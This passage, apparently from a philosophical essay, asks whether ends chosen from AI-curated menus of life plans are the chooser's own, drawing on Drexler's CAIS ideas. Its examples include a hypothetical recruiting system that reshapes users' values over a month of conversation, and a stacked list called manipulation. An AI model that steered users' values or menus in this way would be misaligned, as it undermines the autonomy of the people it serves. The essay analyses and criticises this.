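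A person can direct a large cut by saying very little. The pseudonymous dr s (2023) argues in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* that one bit of information can unlock arbitrarily many bits of optimisation. For example, if the systems had a completely different menu ready for "indoors" and for "outdoors", the surveyor's one-bit answer would redirect the whole cut.

But it could redirect the cut to only two places. With two possible words and four plans on each menu, she could reach at most eight of the thousand plans, and she had no say in which eight. By this count, she controls 3 bits and the systems control 7. If she answered eight well-chosen yes-or-no questions, there could be 256 different menus, enough for every plan to appear on one. Her answers and final choice could then fully determine the plan. Drexler's arrangement allows this, since he suggests using questions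 to draw out people's preferences. The systems would still choose the questions, but many plans would be ruled out for reasons unrelated to anyone's values, such as the library having no free room.

We therefore can't tell from the number of bits whether a cut followed the surveyor's values. For that, we need to know what would have happened if her values had been different.

### Three sets of values and three menus

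Counterfactual sensitivity is whether a person would have chosen a different end if her values, or the menu, had been different. Imagine three versions of the surveyor. One cares most about explaining things, one about being outdoors and one about working quietly alone. Each might receive any of three menus, which makes nine possible choices.

Suppose the menus are broad. All three include teaching, the river and the town's history, and they differ only in the fourth plan.

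| What she values most | Fourth plan: charity board | Fourth plan: food bank | Fourth plan: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining things | Teaching | Teaching | Teaching |
| Being outdoors | River | River | River |
| Working alone | History | History | History |

Here the end she chooses depends on her values, whichever menu she is given. This is reassuring, but the result was easy to get because every menu had something to suit each of the three women. A fourth version who longed to go to sea would find nothing suitable on any of them, so how much the test shows depends on the range of values we try.

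Now suppose each menu is narrow and offers four plans of the same kind.

| What she values most | Four teaching plans | Four outdoor plans | Four archive plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining things | Teaching | Outdoor work | Archive work |
| Being outdoors | Teaching | Outdoor work | Archive work |
| Working alone | Teaching | Outdoor work | Archive work |

If she picks from the list at all, the menu determines what kind of end she gets, though her values may still affect the details. If the menu offered only teaching plans, the woman who loves the outdoors might take school parties along the river, while the solitary one might mark work for a correspondence course. Both would become teachers because the menu offered nothing else, but the system's maker could still truthfully say that the choice was sensitive to their values.

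A change of end when the menu changes isn't always a bad sign. If someone restored the food bank to the surveyor's list, as the ladder restored the grapes to the fox, she might switch to it because she had discovered something better. The narrow menus are worrying because women who care about quite different things all end up doing the same kind of work.

In the last case, the menus are broad again, but a system built to recruit teachers talks to each woman for a month before she sees her menu. By the end of the month, all three care most about explaining things. The rows of this table list the values they had before the conversations began.

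| What she valued most a month earlier | Fourth plan: charity board | Fourth plan: food bank | Fourth plan: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining things | Teaching | Teaching | Teaching |
| Being outdoors | Teaching | Teaching | Teaching |
| Working alone | Teaching | Teaching | Teaching |

Each of these women passes if we test her on the day she chooses. She cares most about explaining things and picks teaching, and if she had cared most about the outdoors that day, she would have picked the river. A table based only on her values that day would be the same as the one for the broad menus without the coaching. We can see the system's influence only by going back to the values she held before the system changed them.

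But we can't require every end to follow from a person's earlier values, or Daniel's love of jazz would never be his own. Christman's test separates these cases better, because it concerns the process that changed the person.

Counterfactual sensitivity can also count against someone who chose for good reasons of her own. An engineer might stand ready to rewrite her menu if she leaned towards the river. The surveyor's table would then have "teaching" in every row, even if the engineer never changed the menu.

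Nobody can live the same week nine times to fill in such a table. But developers can fill in the system's part by repeating a request and changing only the values stated in it, as a researcher could with Owen's request.

### The same choice by the other tests

Suppose the original surveyor picks teaching from four plans that competing systems have cut from a thousand. The other tests give these results:

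- The menu contributes to the range of options Raz required if its plans are worthwhile and really differ.
- She has access to unoffered alternatives if she can read the 996 rejected plans or ask someone who might know of others.
- Her approval on reflection satisfies an endorsement account, even if the systems helped to produce it.
- She passes Christman's test unless the systems influenced her in a way she would have resisted.
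- She understands enough if the systems told her the important facts and she can still stop after a term.
- The systems manipulated her if they stacked the list, as the assistant did for the college.
- If they ranked the four plans by the number of people each would help, the order contains an end that she may not share.

Drexler's arrangement doesn't settle most of these questions, because it specifies who proposes and who chooses but not how to decide which options go on the menu. Two developers could follow it and produce quite different menus. It does make one abuse harder, since an independent critic could point out that the food bank was missing from the menu.

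### Parents and cultures draw up menus too

It may seem unfair to hold AI to these standards. Parents, schools, churches and novels narrow every child's possible ends to a handful long before she leaves home, usually without explaining how, and we don't conclude that the ends she chooses belong to them.

As the comparison with parents shows, an end can come from outside and still be one's own. Parents also have more power than an assistant does. They start influencing a child before she has any values to compare with theirs, they can punish her, and she can't leave the way a user can close a chat.

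Parents, cultures and AI systems differ in how their menus reach people. Parents fit their suggestions to their own child, and other children have other parents. A culture reaches millions but doesn't adjust its suggestions to each person. Its members also disagree, so a boy may hear one thing in church and the opposite in the pub. An AI system could fit its menu to each person while supplying millions from a single source.

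The surveyor's easiest way to find an option missing from her menu is to ring her twin. But if both sisters used one system that fitted its menus to the tastes they share, they would probably get the same four plans, and she would learn nothing new from the call. The more closely the system fitted its menus to those tastes, the less either sister could correct the other's menu.

A single source can also leave out an option for everyone at once. Drexler sees an advantage in central learning, since a widely used service can improve quickly from all its users' successes, failures and complaints. He also suggests using predictions of human disapproval to drop options with very bad side effects. That is sensible for dangerous plans, but a system might treat merely unpopular ones the same way. Suppose 97 in 100 retired people dislike the idea of cooking on a ship. A system that stops suggesting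 it will please nearly all of them, but the other three may never hear of it. Because nobody can then pick it from the menu, the system gets no evidence that anyone would. Ridicule in one village might discourage the idea just as effectively, but people in the next village might not share that attitude.

Drexler could reply that his proposers compete, so one may suggest what another leaves out. How much this helps depends on how different they are. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (comprehensive AI services) says that the 2019 report neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. If three competing planners come from the same foundation model, they may share its omissions. Researchers could check this by asking each planner for four plans for the same hundred people and counting how many plans the lists have in common.

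The difference from parents and culture is greatest for someone who asks one system about everything and whose friends do the same. If the surveyor also talks to her neighbours and reads the library noticeboard, the system is one adviser among many, though an unusually well-informed one.

### What a good menu adds

The surveyor wouldn't have thought of most of the 996 plans that the system left out. Suppose that by herself she would have come up with ten, mostly things her friends have done, such as golf, consultancy and the greenhouse. If three of the four plans on the system's shortlist are new to her, she now has thirteen to consider.

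Drexler hopes for more of this, and thinks AI could help by giving people "a more complete picture of the world", including their opportunities and options. He also writes that good frameworks reveal possibilities that bad ones exclude. If the three new plans are teaching, the river and the town's history, the surveyor's options are now more varied as well as more numerous.

People whose surroundings offer them few options have the most to gain from an AI system's proposals. Hana, for example, feared that her parents were steering her even when she decided for herself. A list from an AI system might be the first she had seen that her parents had not shaped. She would still judge it by the values they gave her, but she could apply those values to new options. Parents also supply menus, and in her case that is a reason to welcome another source.

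Drexler expects AI to expand enormously what people can design and build. If he is right, AI could also propose ends that are missing from the menus we inherit, which mostly list what used to be possible. Forty volunteers can clear rubbish from a stretch of river. If AI systems could do the engineering that once took a large firm several years, the same forty might restore the whole valley and bring back the salmon. Before then, the surveyor could only have wished for the salmon's return, not made it her end, and her father could hardly have suggested it as a way to spend her retirement.

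Such an end could become as much her own as teaching did. She would have to decide whether salmon were worth ten years, work out how the project fitted with her grandchild and her dislike of cold water, and keep caring about it when the work became dull. The system would have supplied the idea, as a friend or a book might have.

The same menu could also displace some of her own ten ideas, unless she wrote them down before reading it. The systems could then put her best ideas on the menu beside their own and criticise them all equally hard.

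They could also keep one extra place on every menu for a harmless plan drawn at random from those they had rejected. Suppose a million people's menus came from the same thousand plans. Each rejected plan would reach about a thousand people. Most would skip the ship's galley in a few seconds, but if three in a hundred liked the idea, about thirty people would find a way of life they might otherwise have missed. Their responses would also show that such people exist, and the system could start suggesting the galley to others like them.
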